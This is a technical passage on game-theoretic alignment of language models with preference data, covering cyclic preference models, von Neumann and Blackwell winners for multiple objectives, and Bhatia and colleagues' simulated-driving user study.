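Self-play can respond to a cycle only if the preference model represents one. The model in Wu and colleagues' experiments reads two responses together, so it can, but comparing every pair gets expensive as the number of responses grows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper design, the General Preference Model (GPM). It reads each response once and represents it as a list of numbers, or vector, v(y). The log-odds that y beats y′ are then

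$$s(y, y') = v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')$$

where W is a matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of s.

In two dimensions, we can picture the vectors as points on a circle. Each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it, with log-odds proportional to the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart and the sine is scaled by 0.8, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.69, or a probability of 2/3, which gives the even cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this cycle would predict a probability of 1/2 for every pair.

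*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies a weakness in this design. If a fourth response beats all three members of the cycle, the three must lie within the half-turn ahead of it on the circle. But points within the same half-turn form a ranking, so they cannot form a cycle. More dimensions help, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of them, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. This limitation is serious because a good target is easiest to identify when one response clearly beats a cycle of mediocre ones.

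The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary reward:

$$s(y, y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')$$

The uneven cycle has a reward part and a cyclic part. Its log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.85 for C over A. Each response's reward is its average log-odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself. The rewards are 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C, which rank A first, C second and B third. Subtracting the reward gaps leaves log-odds of 1.15 for every step of the cycle, so in the cyclic part alone each response beats the next 76% of the time. C still beats A because the cyclic part outweighs the reward gap between them. If one response's reward were large enough, it would beat the others despite the cyclic part.

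The split is less exact in a trained network because it requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained HRC model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably contains some of the ranking too.

On synthetic data with a three-way cycle and one dominant response, HRC learned faster than a four-dimensional GPM and reached higher accuracy. Two-dimensional GPM failed, as expected from the circle argument. The differences were small on RewardBench 2, where a preference model must pick good responses from a set. With Gemma-2B as the base model, HRC scored 57.6%, GPM at most 56.4% and Bradley–Terry 55.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. This benchmark mostly tests whether a model can recognise correct or safe answers, so it provides little evidence about how well a model handles cycles.

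The paper also refines SPPO. In round t, its version, DSPPO, multiplies the reward part of the preference model by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round. This is meant to establish general quality before introducing finer distinctions. With the same Gemma-2B HRC preference model, DSPPO reached a peak AlpacaEval 2.0 score of 44.8% and SPPO reached 43.0%. In a test that trained the larger Gemma-2-9B, HRC with DSPPO scored 52.2%, SPPO with a Bradley–Terry model scored 48.8%, and the model before this training scored 38.4%. These scores can't be compared with those of Wu and colleagues because the judge here was a different model, GPT-4o-mini.

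The improvement is weak evidence that cycles matter in training. Even in the third round, the multipliers are 1.58 for the reward part and 0.42 for the cyclic part, so the better-performing method gives the cyclic part less weight than ordinary SPPO does. The greater weight on the reward part may explain much of the gain.

### What the payoff can and cannot achieve

A developer can use a payoff other than the win rate. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ and examine which properties still hold. Assuming no ties, the game always selects a Condorcet winner, where one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t < 1/2 and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t > 1/2. A preference model can therefore get every margin wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided that it gets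 the majorities right and scores identical responses as a tie.

In a cycle, the von Neumann winner depends on how the payoff treats the margins. If the payoff is the log-odds, the von Neumann winner of the uneven cycle gives C 64% instead of 57%. If the payoff records only which response has the majority, all three get a third. Each version can about as reasonably be called the equilibrium of the judge's preferences, so the preferences alone don't determine the exact shares.

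Keeping the output inside the Smith set requires more. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Ψ(t) and Ψ(1 − t) must add up to twice Ψ(1/2). In practice, the preference model's predictions for the two orders of a pair should add up to one, and Shi and colleagues note that several models in use don't guarantee this. For example, suppose a biased model gives each winner in a three-way cycle a 0.6 chance but each loser 0.2, and gives a fourth response, D, a 0.49 chance against each of the three. An equal mixture of the three scores 0.43 against itself, while D scores at least 0.49 against every response. The game then selects D, even though D loses to all the others. Averaging the prediction for one order with one minus the prediction for the other prevents this.

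Shi and colleagues' main negative result is about matching a target distribution of responses, such as one that reflects the split of opinion. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the target gives each response a probability proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward. Shi and colleagues prove that no single rule for setting the game's payoffs can make the target the only equilibrium for every such distribution. They assume that a response's payoff against itself is a fixed constant and that every other payoff is a smooth function of the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. The function must be the same for every pair and for any number of responses. Under Bradley–Terry, pairwise comparisons reveal exactly this ratio.

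The theorem depends on the last condition. With n responses, a payoff of n − 1 for a match and −π*(y′)/π*(y) otherwise makes the target π* an equilibrium, but nobody knows n for a language model. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. If the payoff is the log-odds, Bradley–Terry holds, β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium of the penalised game is exactly the desired distribution. So the theorem rules out getting proportional output from the payoff alone, but not from the payoff and penalty together.

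### Stackelberg and Markov-chain alternatives

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has two policies act in turn. The leader produces a response, and the follower sees it and tries to produce a better one. Without a penalty, the leader should choose the response that wins most often against its strongest rival. In the uneven cycle, A wins 30% of the time against its strongest rival, B wins 10% and C wins 40%, so the leader always produces C, with no need for a lottery, and the follower answers with B. After training, the follower can improve responses, including those of other models. In a cycle, however, repeated improvement doesn't settle, because the follower replaces C with B, B with A and A with C.

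The leader's choice can also be poor. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three beat D 55% of the time. The leader produces D because its worst defeat is narrower than those of the other three, even though D loses to each of them more often than not. The von Neumann winner would never produce D. A developer who adopts this method should therefore show users the follower's response.

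A Markov-chain approach treats the comparisons as a random walk. The walk starts at any response, draws a challenger at random, and switches to it with the probability that the judge prefers it. After many steps, the share of time spent on each response defines a policy. Negahban, Oh and Shah used this kind of walk to rank items in Rank Centrality (2012). If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and all challengers are equally likely, the shares are proportional to eʳ, the target that Shi and colleagues' games cannot match. If the challengers come from the reference policy instead, the shares match the standard RLHF solution at β = 1.

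The walk also works with cycles, but it offers no worst-case guarantee. In the uneven cycle, it spends 39% of its time on A, 21% on B and 40% on C, and a policy that produces responses in these proportions wins only 44% of comparisons with C. A more basic problem is that many poor responses can together outweigh a good one. Suppose one response beats each of 1,000 equally poor ones 99% of the time. If all challengers are equally likely, the walk spends only 9% of its time on the good response, while the von Neumann winner always produces it.

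## Why the minimax theorem fails with several objectives

The von Neumann winner covers only one objective. With m objectives, comparing two policies gives a score vector, with one win rate for each objective:

$$\mathbf{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \big(P^1(\pi \succ \pi'),\, \dots,\, P^m(\pi \succ \pi')\big)$$

Ideally, one policy would score at least 1/2 on every objective against every comparator. Often no such policy exists, even with only two responses and no preference cycle.

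### Two responses in conflict

Bhatia and colleagues study the most extreme conflict two responses can have, where response A always beats B on the first objective and B always beats A on the second. For example, A might be more accurate and B shorter.

Suppose the policy produces A with probability p and the comparator produces A with probability q. On accuracy, the policy wins when it produces A and the comparator produces B, and it gets half a win when both produce the same response. Its accuracy score is therefore

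$$p(1-q) + \tfrac12\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p-q}{2}$$

By the same arithmetic, its brevity score is 1/2 − (p − q)/2. The two scores always add up to one, and the lower of them is

$$\min_k P^k(\pi \succ \pi') = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{|p-q|}{2}$$

The policy wants p to be close to q, and the comparator wants them far apart, so whoever chooses second has the advantage.

If the comparator chooses first, the policy can copy it. Then p = q, and the policy scores 1/2 on both objectives. It can't score above 1/2 on both, because the two scores add up to one.

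If the policy chooses first, the comparator's best reply is to always play A or always play B, whichever is further from the policy's mix. The score vector is (p/2, 1 − p/2) against A and (1/2 + p/2, 1/2 − p/2) against B.

| Policy | Scores against A | Scores against B | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| A three times in four | (3/8, 5/8) | (7/8, 1/8) | 1/8 |
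| A half the time | (1/4, 3/4) | (3/4, 1/4) | 1/4 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |

The worst score is the smaller of p/2 and (1 − p)/2, so the best choice is the 50–50 mix, which guarantees 1/4. The policy can therefore guarantee only 1/4 if it goes first, but it gets 1/2 if the comparator goes first. With one objective, these two values would be equal by the minimax theorem.

The gap can be wider with more objectives. When the comparator goes first, the value is always 1/2. The policy can score 1/2 on every objective by copying the comparator, and the comparator can keep the policy from scoring more than 1/2 on any one objective by playing that objective's von Neumann winner.

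When the policy goes first, it can guarantee a win rate of at least 1/(2m) on every objective by picking one of the m objectives at random and playing the von Neumann winner for that objective. It can't guarantee more if each objective has its own response that always beats all the others on it. The policy must give at least one of these m responses a probability of 1/m or less. If the comparator always produces that response, the policy's win rate on the matching objective is at most 1/(2m). With a ten-item checklist, the best guarantee could be as low as 5%, though real checklist items rarely conflict so completely.

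### Why randomising doesn't protect the comparator

With one objective, a player who has to go first can protect itself by randomising. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) quotes the conditions for this from a general minimax theorem that Maurice Sion proved in 1958. The payoff must be concave in the strategy of the player who wants it high, so that mixing two strategies gives at least the average of their payoffs. It must also be convex in the strategy of the player who wants it low, so that mixing gives at most the average.

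A win rate on a single objective meets both conditions because it is linear in each policy. The lowest of several win rates is concave in each policy, but in general it is not convex in the comparator. Concavity suits the policy, which is chosen to maximize this lowest win rate. The comparator is chosen to minimize it, and mixing comparator policies can raise it.

Against a comparator that always produces A, the 50–50 policy scores 1/4 on accuracy and 3/4 on brevity. Against one that always produces B, it scores 3/4 on accuracy and 1/4 on brevity. Its worst score is 1/4 in both cases. If the comparator flips a coin between A and B, each score averages to 1/2, so the worst score rises to 1/2. The comparator therefore does better by always producing the same response, but if it has to go first, the policy copies that response.

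Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2021), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, describe the mirror image of this problem. Their learner tries to keep the largest of several losses low, but taking the maximum destroys the concavity in the adversary's action that the minimax theorem requires.

### Letting the opponent choose the objective

The minimax theorem applies again if the opponent chooses an objective together with a response and may randomise over these pairs. The payoff is then the policy's score on that one objective against that one response. In the conflict between A and B, the opponent has four options:

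| Policy's response | Accuracy, against A | Accuracy, against B | Brevity, against A | Brevity, against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

This is an ordinary matrix game, with one number in each cell. The 50–50 policy averages 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4 in the four columns, so it guarantees at least 1/4. If the opponent picks the first or last column with equal probability, each row averages 1/4, so no policy can do better. The value of the game is therefore 1/4 whoever goes first.

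The change doesn't affect the policy's worst score when the policy goes first, because the opponent can then pick the pair on which the policy does worst and gains nothing by randomising. When the opponent goes first, however, randomising over pairs lets it protect itself better. The policy can take the opponent's coin flip into account, but it must choose before the flip determines whether it faces A on accuracy or B on brevity. The coin has to choose the objective and the response together. If the opponent chose them independently, the policy could always secure 1/2 again.

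Zhang and colleagues say self-play is hard to extend to several objectives because the minimax theorem fails. But the theorem holds in the matrix game, where the difficulty seems to come from asymmetry, since the policy chooses a response while the opponent chooses both a response and an objective. The proof that a von Neumann winner always exists relied on the two players being able to swap places. Here they can't, so the value need not be 1/2, and a copy of the policy can't play the opponent's part.

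Self-play can therefore get stuck on a bad policy. A model that plays against a copy of itself scores 1/2 on every objective, whatever it produces. If its reward is its worst score and it always produces A, producing B more often would lower its accuracy score against the copy, and so its reward. Training then keeps it at A, although a comparator that produces B would beat it every time on brevity. A developer could instead train a separate opponent to choose pairs, but self-play was attractive because it avoided that.

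Game theorists have also studied a more cautious approach that considers the worst score on each objective separately. Puerto and Perea (2014), in *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games*, explain that this amounts to letting the opponent use a different strategy on each objective at the same time. A policy is a "Pareto-optimal security strategy" if no other policy improves one of these worst scores without lowering another. According to *Pareto-optimal security strategies as minimax strategies of a standard matrix game* (1999), one can find these strategies by suitably weighting the objectives and solving ordinary matrix games.

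In the conflict between A and B, however, every policy qualifies. A policy's separate worst scores are p/2 and (1 − p)/2, so raising one lowers the other. For the 50–50 policy, both are 1/4. No single comparator can produce both scores, because the two scores against any one comparator add up to one. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) criticises the approach for this kind of excessive caution.

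### Target sets and repeated games

Judging a policy by its worst score treats all objectives alike, but a developer might want at least 0.6 on safety and settle for 0.3 on brevity. A target set, which is the set of acceptable score vectors, can express this preference. The idea comes from *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956). A player can ask whether it can guarantee a payoff inside the set, but not how much it can guarantee, because "more" and "less" have no clear meaning for vectors.

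Abernethy and colleagues distinguish two conditions on a set of payoffs. The set is satisfiable if the player has one strategy that keeps the payoff inside it whatever the opponent plays. It is response-satisfiable if the player can keep the payoff inside it by choosing a reply after seeing the opponent's strategy. When the payoff is one number and the target is "at least c", the two conditions are equivalent, which is another way of stating the minimax theorem.

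For vectors, they can differ. In Abernethy and colleagues' example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair of numbers, and the target is any pair of equal numbers. The first player can reach the target by copying the second, but no number chosen in advance will always work. This target is artificial, since raising one of two equal numbers moves the payoff out of the set. The conflict between A and B shows the same failure with a more natural target, a score of at least 1/2 on both objectives. Copying the comparator always reaches this target, but no fixed policy reaches it against every comparator.

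Blackwell showed that repetition makes up for the difference. Suppose the game is repeated and the first player sees the opponent's past choices. A set is approachable if this player can bring the average payoff ever closer to it, whatever the opponent does. In the form that Abernethy and colleagues give, Blackwell's theorem is that a closed convex set (one that contains its boundary and the line segment between any two of its points) is approachable exactly when it is response-satisfiable.

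The player's method is to keep correcting the average:

1. Find the point in the target set closest to the average payoff so far.
2. Weight the objectives according to how far, and in which direction, the average has to move to reach that point.
3. Play the strategy with the best guarantee in the game with those weights.

The weighted payoff is a single number, so the minimax theorem applies in each round. After T rounds, the distance to the target is at most a constant divided by √T. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) includes this rate in its statement of Blackwell's approachability theorem.

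The method is simple in the conflict between A and B because the average scores for accuracy and brevity add up to one, so at most one of them can be below 1/2. If the accuracy average is below 1/2, the policy produces A, which scores at least 1/2 on accuracy against either response. If the brevity average is below 1/2, it produces B. After T rounds, neither average can be more than 1/(2T) below 1/2, even if the comparator sees the policy's response before choosing its own.

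Lee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for games that may change from round to round. Their algorithm also solves a weighted game each time, with weights that grow exponentially as an objective falls behind. Applied to win rates on m objectives, their bound guarantees an average score on every objective of at least

$$\frac12 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{T}}$$

With ten objectives, about 3,700 rounds are enough to guarantee averages of at least 0.45. With a hundred, the number only doubles.

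### Why a good average doesn't give a good policy

A developer usually has to choose one policy, and the theorem about repeated games doesn't provide one. Bhatia and colleagues show this with the conflict between A and B, where the target of 1/2 on both objectives is approachable but no single policy achieves it.

In each round, the method for the repeated game produces only A or only B, and either policy has a worst score of 0. If the comparator always answers with the other response, the score vectors alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (1/2, 1/2), but every response loses outright on one objective. In any single round, the 50–50 policy would have offered a better guarantee.

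Averaging the policies over all rounds doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the comparator always produces A. The method might also start with A, which gives (1/2, 1/2). Neither objective ever falls behind, so the method keeps producing A. The average policy is then "always A", which has a worst score of 0. With only one objective, however, the average policy from no-regret self-play is close to a von Neumann winner.

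The good average requires seeing what the opponent does. Katz proves in *Infinitely Repeatable Games* that a player who learns nothing about the opponent's past choices can approach a closed set only if some fixed mixture already satisfies it. In the conflict, such a player could guarantee long-run averages of 1/4 on both objectives, but nothing higher.

A language model that doesn't change after release is in the same position. A developer who kept releasing new versions in response to rivals would be playing something closer to Blackwell's repeated game, and could keep the long-run average near 1/2 on both objectives. But each version might still be very weak on one objective, and users only get the current version. Bhatia and colleagues therefore keep Blackwell's target set but drop the repetition, and look for the single policy that comes closest to the target against its worst comparator.

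## The Blackwell winner: definition, computation and first test

Bhatia and colleagues call this policy the Blackwell winner. Given a target set S and a way to measure distance between score vectors, it is the policy whose largest distance from the target, over all comparators, is as small as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\rho\big(\mathbf{P}(\pi \succ \pi'),\, S\big), \qquad \rho(u, S) = \min_{v \in S} \|u - v\|$$

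If a policy's score vector lies in S against every comparator, its distance is zero and it achieves the target.

Raising a score must never make an acceptable vector unacceptable. Bhatia and colleagues give two example target sets for two objectives. One requires a score of at least 0.4 on each. The other requires at least 0.3 on each and a total of at least 0.9, so a high score on one objective can make up for a score as low as 0.3 on the other. Both sets are convex, which most of the theory requires.

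Which policy is closest to the target also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose one policy misses five thresholds by 0.1 each and another misses a single threshold by 0.2. The first is closer under the maximum norm, which counts only the largest miss, but the second is closer if we add the misses up. The examples below use the maximum norm.

We only need to check single responses to find a policy's worst comparator. A comparator that mixes responses produces an average of their score vectors, and an average is never further from a convex set than the furthest of the vectors being averaged.

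The definition becomes simpler when every objective has the same threshold p and p is at least 1/2. The distance is then p minus the policy's lowest score, and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the constant p does not affect which policy is best. The Blackwell winner is simply the policy with the highest worst score:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\min_{y'}\; P^k(\pi \succ y')$$

Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 therefore lead to the same policy. With a low threshold, many policies may achieve the target. All of them are then Blackwell winners, and the definition does not rank them.

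### One objective and weighted sums

With one objective, the natural target is a win rate of at least 1/2. The von Neumann winner of Dudík and colleagues always meets it, so the Blackwell winners are exactly the von Neumann winners.

Weighted sums are also a special case. Suppose a developer gives objective k the weight wₖ, with weights that add up to one, averages the win rates accordingly and finds the von Neumann winner of the result. Bhatia and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that the same policy is a Blackwell winner for the target

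$$S_w = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1]^m : \sum_k w_k r_k \geq \tfrac12 \,\Big\}$$

This set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, limited to the possible scores. The von Neumann winner's weighted average is at least 1/2 against every comparator, so all its score vectors lie in the set and its distance from the set is zero. Every Blackwell winner for this target must therefore also have a distance of zero, which makes it a von Neumann winner of the weighted game. With two equally weighted objectives, the set includes the score vector (1, 0), so a weighted sum allows complete failure on the second objective.

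The converse fails because some Blackwell winners can't be reproduced by any weighted sum. Bhatia and colleagues prove this using the two-response conflict from the previous section, where the Blackwell winner is the 50–50 mix. With unequal weights, the von Neumann winner always produces a single response. With equal weights, all policies tie, so every policy, including the mix, is a von Neumann winner.

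A third response makes the failure clearer. Suppose H is the most helpful response, S is the safest and M is a compromise. On helpfulness, H beats S every time, H beats M 70% of the time and M beats S 60% of the time. On safety, the roles of H and S are swapped. Each cell in the table gives the helpfulness score, then the safety score.

| Policy | Against H | Against S | Against M | Worst score |
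|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.4) | 0 |
| Always S | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | 0 |
| H or S, half each | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.25 |
| Always M | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 |

M has the highest worst score of any policy, so it is the Blackwell winner for a target of 1/2 on both objectives. But no weighting of the two objectives makes it the winner. If helpfulness has weight w, H's weighted win rate over M is 0.4 + 0.3w, and S's is 0.7 − 0.3w. M beats H only if w is below 1/3 and beats S only if w is above 2/3, so it never beats both. H beats both other responses when w is above 1/2, and S does when w is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, H and S tie, and each beats M 55% of the time. Every mixture of H and S is then a von Neumann winner, and no von Neumann winner includes M.

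M's advantage has a price, which the third column shows. The H–S mix beats M 55% of the time on helpfulness and 55% of the time on safety. This is no accident of the numbers. For a fixed policy, the weighted score is linear in the weights and in the comparator, so the minimax theorem applies to those two choices:

$$\max_{w}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\sum_k w_k P^k(\pi \succ \pi') \;=\; \min_{\pi'}\,\max_{k}\, P^k(\pi \succ \pi')$$

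The left side is at least 1/2 exactly when some weighting makes π a von Neumann winner. The right side is below 1/2 exactly when a single comparator beats π on every objective. So if no weighting makes a Blackwell winner a von Neumann winner, some other policy beats it on every objective.

A developer might still choose M. The H–S mix wins on both objectives only when averaged over many draws. Each user sees a single draw, either H, which always loses to S on safety, or S, which always loses to H on helpfulness. M's win rate never falls below 30% on either objective. But M would be the wrong choice if the only rival were the H–S mix.

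Weights can select M if the developer applies them after finding each policy's worst score on each objective. With equal weights, M's worst scores of 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.3, while H's worst scores of 0.5 and 0 average 0.25. S and the H–S mix also average 0.25. The security strategies in the previous section are based on this approach. An ordinary weighted sum fails to select M because it averages the objectives before the comparator is chosen, so the comparator can't be chosen to target a policy's weaker objective.

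Other targets can lead to other policies. M is the only policy that achieves the target of at least 0.3 on each objective and 0.9 in total. If the thresholds are instead 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the Blackwell winner produces H 60% of the time and M 40%, and misses each threshold by at most 0.08.

### Finding the winner

For a finite list of responses, the Blackwell winner with equal thresholds of at least 1/2 is the solution of a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Maximise t subject to

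$$\sum_{y} \pi(y)\,P^k(y \succ y') \;\geq\; t \quad \text{for every response } y' \text{ and objective } k, \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1, \quad \pi(y) \geq 0$$

Bhatia and colleagues write out the programme for one objective and note that adding constraints extends it to several, provided that distance is measured in the maximum norm and the target set has only flat faces. For unequal thresholds pₖ, pₖ − s replaces t, and the programme minimises the miss s subject to s ≥ 0.

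The example with H, S and M has six score constraints, but only two of them matter. If h, s and m are the probabilities of the three responses, the helpfulness score against H must satisfy 0.5h + 0.3m ≥ t, and the safety score against S must satisfy 0.5s + 0.3m ≥ t. Adding these gives 2t ≤ 0.5 + 0.1m, because h + s = 1 − m. So t can't exceed 0.3, and it reaches 0.3 only when m = 1. The two constraints have equal weight in this sum, which corresponds to the opponent's best strategy in the matrix game from the previous section, where the opponent picks "helpfulness, against H" or "safety, against S" with equal probability.

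Puerto and Perea cite an older programme for security strategies that gives each objective its own guarantee instead of one common t. This programme usually has many solutions. In the example, its solutions are all the policies that mix M with at most one of H and S, whereas the common t selects M.

Targets with curved boundaries, or other measures of distance, require more general methods, but the problem remains convex. If two policies are mixed equally, the mixture's score vector against any comparator lies halfway between the two policies' score vectors. Because the target set is convex, the point halfway between their nearest acceptable vectors is also acceptable, so the mixture's distance from the target set is at most the average of the two policies' distances. Since this holds against every comparator, the mixture's worst-case distance is at most the average of the two policies' worst-case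 distances. A search that keeps improving the policy therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Bhatia and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly finds the worst comparator and shifts probability toward responses that reduce the distance. After T steps, for d responses and m objectives, the average policy's worst distance under the Euclidean norm exceeds the minimum by at most

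$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,m \ln d}{T}}$$

With five objectives and 100 responses, about 18,400 steps guarantee an excess of at most 0.05. The number of steps barely depends on the number of responses, but each step has to check every response as a possible comparator.

This is impractical for a language model, which can produce more responses than anyone can list. Zhang and colleagues call the search for the worst comparator infeasible at the scale of today's models. A developer could sample ten responses to a prompt, have a judge compare every pair on five objectives and solve a programme with 11 variables and 50 score constraints. But the solution would give probabilities for only the ten responses, and the developer would still need a way to train the model on those probabilities.

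### How many comparisons it takes

In practice, the preference probabilities have to be estimated from data. The simplest approach is to find the Blackwell winner as if the estimates were correct. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, under the maximum norm, the resulting policy's worst distance exceeds the true minimum by at most twice the largest estimation error. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the true probability, the worst distance computed for any policy is off by at most 0.02. That error can affect both the chosen policy and the truly best one, so the chosen policy's worst distance is at most 0.04 above the minimum.

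The policy can change much more than its worst score. M has a win rate of 0.3 against H on helpfulness and against S on safety. If both rates were 0.26, M would still be the Blackwell winner, with a worst score of 0.26. If both were 0.24, the winner would be the H–S mix, which never produces M and has a worst score of 0.25. Two developers with slightly different data could therefore train very different models, each with a nearly optimal worst score.

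With d responses and k objectives, there are roughly d²k probabilities to estimate. If each comparison covers a random pair on a random objective, an excess distance of ε requires about

$$n \approx \frac{d^2 k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. For ten responses, five objectives and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 200,000. For 100 responses, it gives 20 million. These numbers apply to one prompt, because a different prompt has different responses. If distance adds up the misses instead, the guarantee requires k² times as many comparisons.

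Bhatia and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They construct two sets of preferences that differ only in how the first two responses compare with each other. In one set, the two responses tie on every objective, so always producing the first meets a target of 1/2 on every objective. In the other, the objectives conflict slightly over which of the two is better, and no policy meets the target. Random comparisons rarely involve this pair, so it takes about d²k/ε² of them to tell the two cases apart. The result applies to at least four responses and two objectives, and only when the number of comparisons exceeds a multiple of d⁴k. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether this minimum number of comparisons is necessary.

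Some problems need less data, such as a larger version of rock-paper-scissors that Bhatia and colleagues analyse. It has one objective, and each response beats half of the others 75% of the time and loses to the rest 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner produces all responses equally often, so errors in individual estimates tend to cancel. Once there is enough data, the requirement falls from about d²/ε² to about d/ε². A Blackwell winner like M, which produces a single response, would not benefit from this averaging.

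### When a mixture is more than its parts

These calculations all assume that win rates are linear, meaning that a policy that mixes A and B equally has a win rate halfway between those of A and B. Bhatia and colleagues doubt that this holds for people's overall preferences. They imagine two policies for a self-driving car, A built for comfort and B for speed, and suppose that 60% of people prefer A overall. Under linearity, an equal mixture would win 1/2 · 0.5 + 1/2 · 0.4 = 45% of comparisons with A, but in their example a majority prefers the mixture to both A and B because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

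They solve this by assuming linearity for each objective separately but not for the overall preference. The idea is that people can answer a narrow question, such as which car is faster, more consistently than a broad one. The overall preference can then depend on the separate scores in any way, including ways that reward balance.

For language models, linearity holds by definition, because a win rate is an average over sampled responses. This applies to an overall win rate too, so no mixture can beat a response that beats all the others. The argument that people might prefer a mixture to any of its parts applies only if they experience the mixture as a whole, as passengers in a car might, but someone who asks a chatbot one question sees only one response.

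### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five driving policies they programmed for simulated cars. Policy A keeps right and drives slowly, B keeps left and drives as fast as possible, C is cautious and avoids collisions, D steers toward other cars and obstacles, and E stays in the centre lane and overtakes when it can. Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk watched recordings of each pair and chose which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would prefer to ride in.

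C won the overall question against each of the other four, with 57% to 75% of the vote, so it was also the von Neumann winner. It won under all nine weightings the researchers tried, including the average of the weights participants reported. On conservativeness, the majorities formed a cycle in which A beat D (57%), D beat C (52%) and C beat A (55%). With about 50 people, such narrow majorities could easily be chance.

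The researchers fixed two target sets before collecting the data. The first required scores of at least 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the five questions, in the order listed above. The second required at least 0.25 on every question and a total of at least 0.9 for aggressiveness and collision risk. They computed a Blackwell winner for each set. The first winner, R1, mixed all five policies, with 31% probability on E and 30% on C. The second, R2, put 65% on E and 31% on C.

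A second group of 41 people then compared R1 and R2 with the original five. On the overall question, R2 beat C by 27 people to 14 (66%). If people were equally likely to prefer either, R2 would do at least this well 2.98% of the time. R1 lost to C, which 71% preferred.

Bhatia and colleagues hypothesized that some target set leads to a policy people prefer to the overall von Neumann winner, and that target sets fixed in advance do better than weighted sums. They conclude that the results support both hypotheses. The first requires only one success, and they tested two mixtures. If neither were really better than C, the chance of at least one doing this well could be as high as 6%. The statistical evidence for R1's defeat is stronger than for R2's victory, since an even split of opinion would produce a loss that large only 0.6% of the time. All nine weightings led to the same policy, so the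 comparison with weighted sums tests only one alternative.

R1's defeat is only weak evidence against the Blackwell winner, though, because the first target was too easy. In the first group's data, E meets it on its own, so E was also a Blackwell winner, and R1 was one of many. The second target was tighter, and neither C nor E meets it alone. C wins only 11% of comparisons with B on quickness, and E narrowly misses the required total against C. A mixture of C and E meets the target if C's share is between 29% and 33%, and such a mixture is very close to R2. Since both targets were achievable, the study did not test the case where no policy meets the target. The Blackwell winner is then the nearest policy, which is what distinguishes it from a simple list of requirements.

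We can also use the data to check linearity, since the first group's answers predict how each mixture should do against C. The comparison below uses the win rates Bhatia and colleagues published for both groups.

| Win rate against C | R2, predicted | R2, observed | R1, predicted | R1, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% | 45% | 32% |
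| Quicker | 43% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% | 44% | 20% |
| Lower collision risk | 45% | 59% | 44% | 32% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% | 40% | 29% |

With 41 people, a typical sampling error is about 8 percentage points, and several of the gaps are around three times that. Linearity therefore seems to fail on the separate objectives, where the theory assumes it, as well as overall.

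The way the cars mixed policies may explain much of this. They drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so an 80-step drive contained five draws and changed style along the way. Viewers judged the drive as a whole, and one bad stretch may have been enough to make all of it look aggressive. The chance that at least one stretch came from the reckless policies B and D was 83% with R1 and 14% with R2. The mixing doesn't explain why R2 looked less aggressive than C, when 57% of the first group had found E more aggressive than C. The researchers couldn't ensure that the same people took part in both phases, so the second group may have had different tastes.

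Each viewer saw a blend, so R2 is more like the compromise response M than the H–S lottery. The equivalent for a language model would be a single new response that combines several styles, rather than a lottery over existing responses.

One reviewer of Bhatia and colleagues' paper noted that the objectives overlap, since a less aggressive car usually has a lower collision risk and a quicker one is usually less conservative. Another objected that the result depends heavily on the target set, which the paper gives no method for choosing. People's overall preferences also don't clearly favour policies with a high worst score. E's lowest score on any objective against any of the original policies is 0.32 and C's is 0.11, yet 61% of the first group preferred to ride with C.

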